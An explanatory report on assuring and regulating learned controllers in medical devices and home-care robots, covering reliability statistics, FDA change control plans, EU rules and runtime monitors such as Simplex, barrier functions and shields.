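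In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024), Kovatchev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate an existing insulin algorithm, then had 15 people use each for 20 hours, in random order. Glucose was in range 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the original. Given identical inputs, the two controllers' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which is useful in a small pump.

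These researchers could use the original algorithm to calculate the correct output for any input they could think of, then compare it with the network's. They could run millions of such comparisons without a patient. The hip robot's manufacturer has no original algorithm to use as a specification. Even with one, the average difference can be small while the difference at a few inputs is large, like the jump in the toy controller's pull, and 300 hours of use by 15 people is far too little to find rare errors.

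### A learned exoskeleton controller

An exoskeleton's controller is more like the hip robot's because it applies force to a moving person. In *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation* (2024), Molinaro and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the turning forces at the wearer's hips and knees from sensors on the exoskeleton. The motors then supplied part of the estimated forces. Across 28 activities, from walking to sharp sideways turns, the estimates agreed well with laboratory measurements (average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

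The researchers also measured how hard wearers worked in ten activities. The exoskeleton reduced their energy use, or the work done by their joints, by 5.3 to 19.7 per cent compared with wearing the same device while its motors supplied no torque. That comparison isolates the controller's contribution, but it doesn't show whether people would do better without the device and its weight.

The study is good evidence that one learned controller can help with many movements without anyone adjusting it for each. Because the wearers were able-bodied and the main results were averages, it doesn't show that the exoskeleton would be safe for hip patients. A patient may fall because of one badly timed push among thousands of good ones. To support a medical claim, a manufacturer would have to test patients and record stumbles and falls as well as energy use.

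### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a device fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The probability that it gets through n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians look for the p at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

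By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. The hip robot would need 6,000 lifts without an early pull to support a claim of early pulls in no more than one lift in 2,000. A single early pull raises the requirement to about 9,500 lifts. The exact formula is better for small n. It gives an upper bound of 22 per cent for the 12 clean stops in Ding and colleagues' tests.

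The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a device fails no more than once in a million hours, a manufacturer needs about three million hours without a failure. One device running day and night would take 342 years to reach that total. A fleet of 10,000 home robots, each running two hours a day, would take 150 days, but the manufacturer would have sold all of them before the evidence was complete.

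These figures hold only if the test resembles real use. Six thousand lifts in a bright laboratory say very little about dark living rooms.

The trials must also be independent, and repeated lifts by the same patient usually aren't. If the network wrongly estimates how one patient leans, it may repeat the error on each of his lifts. A common correction divides the number of lifts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of lifts per patient and ρ measures how alike one patient's lifts are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.1, 1,000 lifts by each of six patients count as only about 59 independent lifts, and the upper bound is roughly 5 per cent. Ten lifts by each of 600 patients count as about 3,200, and the bound falls to about one in 1,050.

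Finally, the system must stay the same. If the manufacturer retrains the network after 5,000 clean lifts, it can't simply count those lifts as evidence for the new version. The FDA can authorise some planned updates in advance, but the earlier tests are still tests of the old software. A robot that learns continually may never keep the same parameters long enough to build up a test record.

### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

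*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that testing cannot practically demonstrate the low failure rates expected of flight controls. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, this would take 34 years.

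They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of two independently written programs to estimate how often both fail at once. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so if each program fails once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the rates can underestimate how often they fail together. To show that the programs fail independently, engineers would have to observe how often both fail at once, which takes as long as testing the combined system. Two networks trained on the same recordings would have the same problem.

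In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who knows almost nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. If that person initially thinks every failure rate is equally plausible, the probability that the program survives another s hours is t/(t + s), so the chance of surviving a second period as long as the first is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has about a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million.

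Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion depends on how little the assessor knows before the test. An assessor with good reasons to expect a reliable program can justifiably be more confident after the same test. Littlewood and Strigini found that these reasons, including a careful development process and experience with similar products, help only modestly. Such reasons probably help less for a learned controller, because nobody can read its parameters to confirm that the design is sound.

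The argument applies to any system treated as a black box. The low failure rates in ISO 13849-1 do not contradict it, because they describe hardware whose parts engineers can measure separately.

### How devices get by with less

Medical devices reach patients with far less testing than this, partly because regulators do not require a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and the alternative treatment is often dangerous too. People with type 1 diabetes make mistakes when they calculate their own insulin doses, so a controller that sometimes gives a wrong dose can still make them safer overall.

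Manufacturers can also reduce how much depends on the controller. The closed-loop guidance recommends considering limits on the dose, on how fast it changes and on the total over time, including any medication the body has not yet responded to. Suppose a learned controller orders a dangerous dose once in 1,000 hours, and a separate limiter misses one such order in 10,000. A dangerous dose then gets through once in ten million hours. The manufacturer can verify both rates by testing in a reasonable time. This calculation holds only if a controller failure doesn't make the limiter more likely to fail. Like the robot's force limiter, a dose limiter can't stop a moderate command at the wrong moment, such as a normal dose for someone who has just gone for a run.

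Insulin also acts slowly. Glucose usually takes tens of minutes to reach a dangerous level, which leaves time for an alarm to sound and for the user to eat something. A patient whom the hip robot pulls off balance may hit the floor in about a second, so the robot's manufacturer can't argue, as the maker of an insulin controller can, that somebody will notice the error and correct it in time.

Simulation fills some of the remaining gap. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. Researchers built it on decades of measurements of how the body handles glucose and insulin, and could use it to try a new algorithm on 300 virtual patients before any real ones. No simulator of frail people standing up has a comparable record.

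### Evidence after sale

Since trials are too small to detect rare harms, some of the evidence has to come from ordinary use. Tandem followed more than 3,000 Control-IQ users for a year (Graham et al., *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate of Severe Hypoglycemia and Diabetic Ketoacidosis Than Historical Data*, 2024). Adults had about 10 episodes of severe hypoglycemia per 100 patient-years, compared with about 29 in the historical data.

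The comparison favours the controller, although people who choose a new device may differ from those in older records. But the rate in wider use was nearly twice the upper bound of 5.4 from the randomised trial, in which nobody had a severe low. The trial was good and its bound was calculated correctly, but the two studies may have counted events differently, and trial participants generally receive closer attention than ordinary customers.

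Performance can also drift after sale, which the FDA's draft guidance attributes to changes in patients, patterns of disease and the model's input data. For an insulin controller, the cause might be a new sensor that reads slightly low. The agency recommends that manufacturers plan how to detect such changes, and warns that users may be less likely to notice them when a device is highly automated. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the agency's request for comment on how to measure performance in use.

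A manufacturer can detect drift that no single user could. If the hip robot's rate of early pulls doubled from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, a patient who stands up ten times a day would have one every 100 days instead of every 200, and would hardly notice. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, the daily total would rise from about 50 to about 100, far more than chance would explain. But someone or something has to record each early pull. The network cannot do so reliably, because it pulls early when it wrongly classifies the patient as ready, and would therefore record the pull as correctly timed.

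Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but these reports are a poor way to detect a device's errors in judgement. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. The other devices probably had problems that went unreported. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports and judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them. They couldn't tell in another 148. A nurse who sees a patient fall can report the fall, but may have no way of knowing that the network misread a dressing gown.

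Branden Lee, Patrick Kramer and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices authorised up to November 2024 in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (about 6 per cent). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and about 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

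That last finding supports testing on patients before sale, but it doesn't prove that missing tests caused the recalls. A device may have no recalls because few hospitals use it or because nobody has noticed its errors. The count also includes faults that have nothing to do with learning. In 2024, Tandem recalled an iPhone app for its insulin pump because the app could crash repeatedly and drain the pump's battery. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. The dosing algorithm had worked as designed, so a trial of its decisions would not have revealed the crashes.

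## Approving software updates before they are made

The FDA authorises a specific version of a device based on test results for that version, but improving a learned controller usually produces a new version.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA reviews a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation before it makes any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as retraining the lifting network. This rule protects patients from untested changes, but it also delays corrections. A manufacturer that knows its robot pulls shorter patients too early has to wait for a review before it can install a better network. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on the oversight of adaptive medical AI, the models in devices on the market are generally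 frozen.

### How the FDA came to approve changes in advance

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe their planned changes in the original submission. The agency would review the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer could then make those changes without asking again. The FDA called this a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The section covers all medical devices, whether or not they use AI.

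The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for machine learning in April 2023. The final version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), extended the guidance to AI in general. In the legal commentary *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found few other differences in which changes qualify or what a plan must contain. The agency reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). Plans remain optional, and a manufacturer without one can still make a new submission for each significant change.

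### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must achieve. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Improve the lifting network as data becomes available" would be too vague, because nobody could tell which tests would be enough. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make updates, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same updates.

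The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It has four components:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data, keep test data away from the developers and establish the right answers. For the hip robot, two physiotherapists might independently mark on video the moment when each patient was ready to stand.
- **Retraining.** The manufacturer identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured decline in performance.
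- **Evaluation.** The manufacturer sets acceptance limits in advance and compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
- **Release.** The manufacturer describes how it will install the update, inform users, and monitor the results. The FDA also suggests considering when to return devices to an earlier version.

If a new version misses an acceptance limit, the manufacturer must record the failure and not install that version. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a broken camera in the test room. This exception is reasonable, but repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by chance. Suppose a version that is just bad enough to fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing anyway. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions on fresh data, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least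 one passes. The record of failures lets an inspector see the other attempts.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of the changes. For each change, the manufacturer compares the device with only that change to the unchanged device. The manufacturer also explains how the changes affect one another and describes their combined effect.

### Which changes fit

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for advance approval: improvements in measured performance, new inputs or compatible equipment, and use in a particular subgroup of the patients the device already covers. A planned change must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep it within its indications for use, which specify the patients and conditions it is for.

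The guidance uses invented devices to show which changes a plan can cover. One device analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its manufacturer may add new smartphones under the plan if their cameras meet a stated minimum, but adding a thermal camera needs a new submission because the plan didn't mention one. A version for patients to use themselves also needs a new submission, since they may misunderstand a result that a doctor would interpret correctly.

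In another hypothetical example, a device sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, even though the retraining was permitted.

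A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, for which the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't loosen an acceptance limit after a disappointing result.

### Retraining the hip robot for shorter patients

In the earlier example, the hip robot pulled early six times in 12,000 lifts, and five of those pulls were in the 1,000 lifts by patients under 1.5 metres tall. Suppose the FDA authorised the robot for adults of all heights, on condition that a physiotherapist stays beside shorter patients. The only change in the manufacturer's plan is to retrain the network on recordings of more patients under 1.5 metres. The authorisation already covers these patients, so this type of change is suitable.

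The plan could require the manufacturer to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new version pulls early in no more than one in 500 lifts by shorter patients. The old version's measured rate was one in 200. By the rule of three, the manufacturer needs 1,500 independent lifts without an early pull. If each patient makes ten lifts, and each patient's lifts are as alike as in the previous section's example, it needs 2,850 lifts by 285 patients. Even if retraining made the robot as reliable for shorter patients as for everyone else, at one early pull in 11,000 lifts, it would still fail this test by chance about one time in four.

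The manufacturer also has to run a regression test, which checks that the update has not made the robot worse for taller patients. A network that learns to wait longer for short patients may pull too late for tall ones. The manufacturer can feed the sensor recordings from the 11,000 earlier lifts with taller patients into the new network and see when it would have started to pull. This check covers only the start of each lift, before the patient reacts to the arm, so the plan should also require new lifts with taller patients.

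If the new version passes, the manufacturer could release it in stages, starting with 100 robots in clinics where a physiotherapist attends every lift and presses a button after each early pull. At ten lifts a day each, these robots would perform 30,000 lifts in 30 days. At the old overall rate of one early pull in 2,000 lifts, the manufacturer would expect 15.

The plan could require a return to the old version if the physiotherapists count 25 or more events. A count that high would occur about 1 per cent of the time if the rate had not changed, and about 84 per cent of the time if it had doubled. Waiting for more evidence would reduce false alarms, but patients would bear the risk in the meantime.

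The robot can keep the old parameters in memory so that rollback takes seconds, but it should switch versions only while it is charging and nobody is holding the grip. After each switch, it should check that the force limiter still intervenes at 150 newtons. Rollback prevents further harm from the new version, but it can't undo a fall, so the first stage should be small and well supervised.

If the retrained network also turns out to work well for people recovering from a stroke, the manufacturer still can't sell the robot to stroke clinics under this plan, because the authorised use covers only patients recovering from hip operations. People who have had a stroke may have one weak arm and poor balance, so the original risk assessment might not cover the ways they could fall.

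A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer made it. If the protocol says two physiotherapists will mark when patients are ready, and the manufacturer uses a computer program instead, it has not followed the protocol and will probably need a new submission. The FDA reaches the same conclusion about a hypothetical ventilator program whose manufacturer had to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol.

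### An update to a lung scan program

Fibresolve, a program that analyses chest scans for signs of the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the new version with the authorised one on the same 300 patients. The team, which included staff of the manufacturer, made one change listed in the plan, adding a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of this information is missing, the program uses the old model.

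The plan required the test to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more in detecting the disease or in correctly clearing patients without it. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, compared with 29. The test showed that the new version was not much worse, but the improvement could easily be due to chance.

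Testing both versions of the software on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients cannot distort it. But repeated use of one test set can make later versions look better than they are, so the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

A scan program is also easier to update than a robot, because the old and new versions can read the same scan, and the scan doesn't change in response to the program's output.

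### Automatic updates and local differences

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning, as well as changes that people review and install. It also covers local changes, which differ between hospitals or patients. The agency has not promised to approve either. It says automatic changes add complexity, suggests that manufacturers set limits on them, and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with reviewers before submitting a plan. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), staff said the guidance also applies to generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it. The agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests after modifying their devices, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

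The force multiplier from the home robot example would be a good candidate for a plan. Its changes are automatic and local, but they stay within a range that the manufacturer can test in advance. If the multiplier was already part of the authorised design, the manufacturer could argue that the robot needs no plan for it, because using a tested feature doesn't modify the device.

Retraining the whole network separately in every robot would be much harder to justify. A fleet of 10,000 robots that learned overnight could end up with 10,000 different networks. Each robot could test its new network on stored recordings, but it could not recruit 285 patients overnight. The manufacturer could instead collect data from the fleet, retrain one network centrally and test it before releasing it to every robot. This way the controller would still learn from experience, but each released version would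 be a frozen model.

### How many devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a PCCP, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). They considered this a missed opportunity and noted that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans.

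Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or about 17 per cent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. These two figures total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference, since the FDA's database and the device's own public summary disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans. A small minority of AI devices appear to have plans, but the exact share is uncertain.

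Most planned changes to the radiology devices involve retraining on new data, adding compatibility with more equipment, or improving the algorithm. These changes suit software that reads images, and they give little indication of how the FDA would treat a plan for a controller that moves a patient.

The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 90 per cent of plans had a public list of changes and 83 per cent had a protocol, but only 72 per cent had all four elements the researchers looked for. The radiology summaries averaged five out of eight for completeness. None described continuous performance monitoring or the level of decline that would trigger retraining. The manufacturers may have given the FDA these details in confidence, but a hospital that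 buys the device can't check them.

### Updates under IEC 62304 and EU law

The other rules deal with updates in different ways. The Machinery Regulation and the EU AI Act each have their own definition of "substantial modification".

| Rule | What happens to a planned update | Continual learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on PCCPs | No new submission if the update follows the authorised plan | Possible in principle, if the plan sets limits that the manufacturer can test |
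| IEC 62304 | The manufacturer analyses, approves and tests each change | Hard to reconcile with the approval of each change, unless learning only adjusts a tested setting |
| Machinery Regulation | Not a substantial modification if the manufacturer foresaw or planned it | Planned learning is not a substantial modification, but must not create a hazard |
| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the provider determined and documented it at the first assessment | Covered, but only for changes determined in advance |

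IEC 62304 sets out what a manufacturer must do each time a problem or a proposed change arises, but it contains no procedure for getting a regulator's approval in advance. If an investigation of early pulls leads the manufacturer to retrain the network, the manufacturer must approve a change request, repeat the affected development steps, and check that the change solves the problem without causing new ones. A PCCP removes the need for a new FDA submission, but the manufacturer must still do this work.

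These steps are designed for changes that somebody decides on before they reach patients, so they fit continual learning badly. A manufacturer could reasonably treat the force multiplier as a setting, like the height of a seat, because the released software already defines what each value does. Millions of changing parameters would be much harder to describe as settings because they determine almost everything the controller does.

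The Machinery Regulation applies to non-medical home robots. A physical or digital change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require further protection, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The European Union's definition of a machine's lifetime includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresaw, which supports treating planned updates as part of the original product.

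The definition suits changes to a machine's structure better than changes to how its software makes decisions. Suppose a home-care company installs its own lifting network in the robots it has bought. If the new network can make the arm pull so hard that the robot tips forward, and the company has to add a heavier base, the change meets all the conditions and the company takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified robot. If the network instead makes the arm pull at the wrong moment more often, the risk also rises, but the change counts only if the remedy involves one of the listed forms of protection. Retraining the network isn't on the list, though it might be a better remedy than adding a guard.

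The Regulation's exclusion for planned changes gives the original manufacturer more freedom than the FDA's system does. FDA reviewers examine the plan and can reject it, whereas under the Regulation the manufacturer usually decides for itself which changes to include in its plan. It can't use a plan to excuse a dangerous update, because the robot must still meet the safety requirements, including the ban on hazardous changes during learning. If a notified body has certified a learned safety function, the manufacturer must also tell that body about changes that could affect conformity. But if a lifting network performs no safety function, the manufacturer doesn't have to show the plan to anyone outside the company before the update.

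The AI Act's rule is closest to the FDA's. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider determined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's description of these changes must be. A provider could write "the force multiplier may vary between 0.8 and 1.2", which sets a clear limit, or "the network may adapt to the user", which might describe the same robot but would allow almost any change. The rule should apply to the hip robot from August 2028, when the Act's high-risk requirements take effect for medical devices.

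The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent yet. The European Commission proposed adding PCCPs in December 2025, and lawmakers were still negotiating in August 2026. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the proposal but argue that it covers only changes a manufacturer can anticipate. It would not accommodate a diagnostic model that keeps learning from whatever data it receives, or a system that consults a changing database. They see a conflict between rules designed for stable products and systems designed to evolve. But this limit also makes the plans useful, because a reviewer can't assess a change that nobody has described.

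### Can small changes add up to a different device?

A series of permitted updates could gradually produce a device that the FDA would not have authorised. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that continue to learn, but the concern applies equally to frozen models that a manufacturer replaces every few months.

If each update to the hip robot is allowed to increase the rate of early pulls by up to 10 per cent over the previous version, ten updates could make the rate 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as high. The rate could rise from one early pull in 2,000 lifts to about one in 770, even though every update met its limit. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the latest one. If the manufacturer also applies the 10 per cent limit to the comparison with the original, the total increase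 can't exceed 10 per cent.

A test comparing the two versions must include enough lifts to detect a difference between them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase in a failure rate of one in 2,000 lifts, the manufacturer would need about 2.6 million lifts with each version. No clinical trial could be that large, so only monitoring after release can detect such a small increase. If 10,000 robots each performed ten lifts a day, they would complete 2.6 million lifts in 26 days.

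The original version also becomes a less useful benchmark over time. If hospitals start sending patients home earlier, the robot will help weaker people than those in the first test. A new version might match the original on the old recordings and still perform worse than it for current patients. The manufacturer should keep the old test for comparison and add new patients to it. It should also run the original version on the new patients, because otherwise it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the network or the patients.

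Some changes may go undetected in every comparison because nobody chose to measure them. For example, each update might delay the start of the pull by a tenth of a second without increasing the number of early pulls. After ten updates, the robot would respond one second later than the original, and some patients might try to stand before it helped. A manufacturer can guard against this by also comparing the timing, peak force and duration of each lift with the original, but it still has to think of the relevant measurements.

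A manufacturer that claims substantial equivalence to an earlier device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) must compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This FDA requirement guards against drift from one product to the next, because a competitor can't justify a weaker robot by pointing to updates that the FDA never reviewed individually. Once the FDA clears the modified device in a later submission, that version can serve as the new point of comparison.

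In that later submission, the manufacturer summarises the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether each one was adequate. It relies largely on the manufacturer to have followed the plan. Outsiders can do little to check, because the public summaries of the radiology plans omit performance monitoring. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events might not reveal one.

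## Runtime monitors and fallback actions

A runtime monitor works while the robot is in use and intervenes when the robot is about to cross a limit, whereas clinical trials and update plans produce evidence about a network before patients use it. The home robot's force limiter is a very simple monitor that compares one sensor's reading with one limit, and its only response is to hold the arm still. More elaborate monitors predict what the robot will do next and can hand control to a second controller, called the fallback.

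Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its onboard monitor detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

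The untrusted controller in that aircraft was a person, but it could have been a neural network. The monitor's checks depend on where the aircraft is heading, not on how the controller computed its commands. An engineer can therefore verify the monitor without verifying the network, and doesn't have to repeat the work when the network grows or changes.

### One control cycle

Suppose the home robot is driving towards the woman's chair, and its network issues a command every 20 milliseconds. In each cycle, the monitor uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest person and reads the robot's speed from its wheels. It then predicts where the robot would stop if it carried out the network's command for one more cycle and then braked. The limit is that the robot must not touch anyone while driving. If it would stop before reaching the person, the monitor passes the command to the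 motors unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor replaces the command with full braking.

The monitor has to check whether braking would still work, because once the robot touches someone it is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The distance the robot needs depends on its speed v, the delay t before the brakes take hold, and its deceleration a:

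stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.2 metres during a 0.2-second delay and another 0.25 metres while braking at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.45 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore trigger braking before a person is that close. At half the speed, the robot needs about 0.16 metres.

Each number in the formula is an assumption that can be wrong. If the scanner can overestimate distance by 5 centimetres, the monitor has to act at 0.50 metres. If a polished floor halves the robot's deceleration, the monitor has to act at 0.70 metres. If a busy computer lengthens the delay to half a second, it has to act at 0.75 metres. The formula also assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres in the 0.7 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the monitor would have to act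 at 1.57 metres.

An engineer can derive such a formula in advance for a wheeled base. For a machine with many joints, it may be easier to simulate the fallback again in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues explain that simulation works better in changing surroundings, but that its predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they go.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on an aviation standard, traces it to a 1998 proposal by Seto and colleagues. Its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment and replace them while the equipment was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the architecture to deep learning. A high-performance controller without safety guarantees normally runs the system,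 a simple safe controller serves as the backup, and a monitor switches between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

The safe controller can do a simpler job than the learned one, a difference that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. The home robot's network has to steer the robot around furniture to the right chair, while the fallback program only has to brake, which makes it simple enough for an engineer to verify.

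In the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. The home robot would therefore stay stopped in the hall after the first time it braked for a grandchild. Phan and colleagues return control to the network once it is safe to do so, and retrain the network in the meantime. The return needs a margin, because a robot that brakes 0.45 metres from the child and sets off again at 0.46 will lurch back and forth. The monitor might therefore wait until the child is a metre away. Retraining is harder to accept in a regulated product, because the model is no longer frozen and keeps changing after its tests.

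Engineers normally verify the fallback before the system goes into use. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks during operation can replace that step, so the fallback can also be a neural network. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The proof still depends on a correct model of how the aircraft move.

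### Barrier functions

A Simplex monitor replaces the network's command completely. A control barrier function changes it only as much as necessary. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the home robot's base, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.3 metres. The monitor then enforces the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

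The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The robot may use up its margin no faster than α times what is left. With α at 2 per second, a robot 1.3 metres from the woman has a margin of 1 metre and may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.8 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, at 0.4 metres it is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.3 metres the robot may not approach at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h never falls below zero, because it shrinks no faster than the exponential curve h(0) · e^(−αt).

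For an arm with several joints, many different commands may satisfy the condition. The monitor picks the one closest to the network's command u_net by solving a small optimisation problem in each cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

If the network's command satisfies the condition, the monitor does not change it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) applies the method to driver assistance and to a robot walking over stepping stones.

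The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, not directly to the robot. The formula assumes that the base reaches its new speed at once. With a delay of 0.2 seconds at 1 metre per second, the base travels another 20 centimetres, so the engineer should increase the limit from 0.3 metres to at least 0.5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to physical models that are somewhat wrong.

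Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If a child runs toward a stationary robot at 1.6 metres per second, the margin shrinks at that rate and braking can't slow it. Once the child is within 1.1 metres, standing still breaks the condition and the robot would have to back away. A manufacturer has to decide in advance what the monitor does if there is a wall behind the robot.

### Shields for trial-and-error learning

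Networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, try dangerous actions as well as useful ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a monitor, called a shield, that can run during training. Developers can place the shield before the network, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the network, where it replaces only unsafe actions.

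The home robot's network might choose among waiting, pulling and lowering. A shield could rule out pulling whenever a pressure mat shows that the woman's feet aren't on the floor. To build the shield, the developers need a simplified model of the environment that includes every dangerous outcome they want to prevent. If the model has no state for "feet on the floor but asleep", the shield will let the robot pull her while she sleeps.

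| Design | Sensors must | Physical model must | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Show how close the system is to the limit | Predict where the fallback will take the system | The switch must happen early enough to cover every delay |
| Barrier function | Measure the margin accurately and often | Predict how each command changes the margin | Basic theory assumes an immediate response, so engineers add a margin |
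| Shield | Identify the current state in the simplified model | Include every dangerous result of each action | The shield must act before the chosen action begins |

### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

All these designs need an explicit limit. Nobody can write one for images of a woman who is ready to stand, so a manufacturer may add a monitor that checks whether the current image resembles the training data. The monitor might compare the network's internal values for that image with its values for the training images, and raise an alarm when they differ too much.

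False alarms are a serious problem because the monitor checks so often. If it checks ten times a second and has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, it raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, or about 720 times over two hours of daily use. If a lift takes five seconds and the checks are independent, about 40 per cent of lifts would include at least one false alarm.

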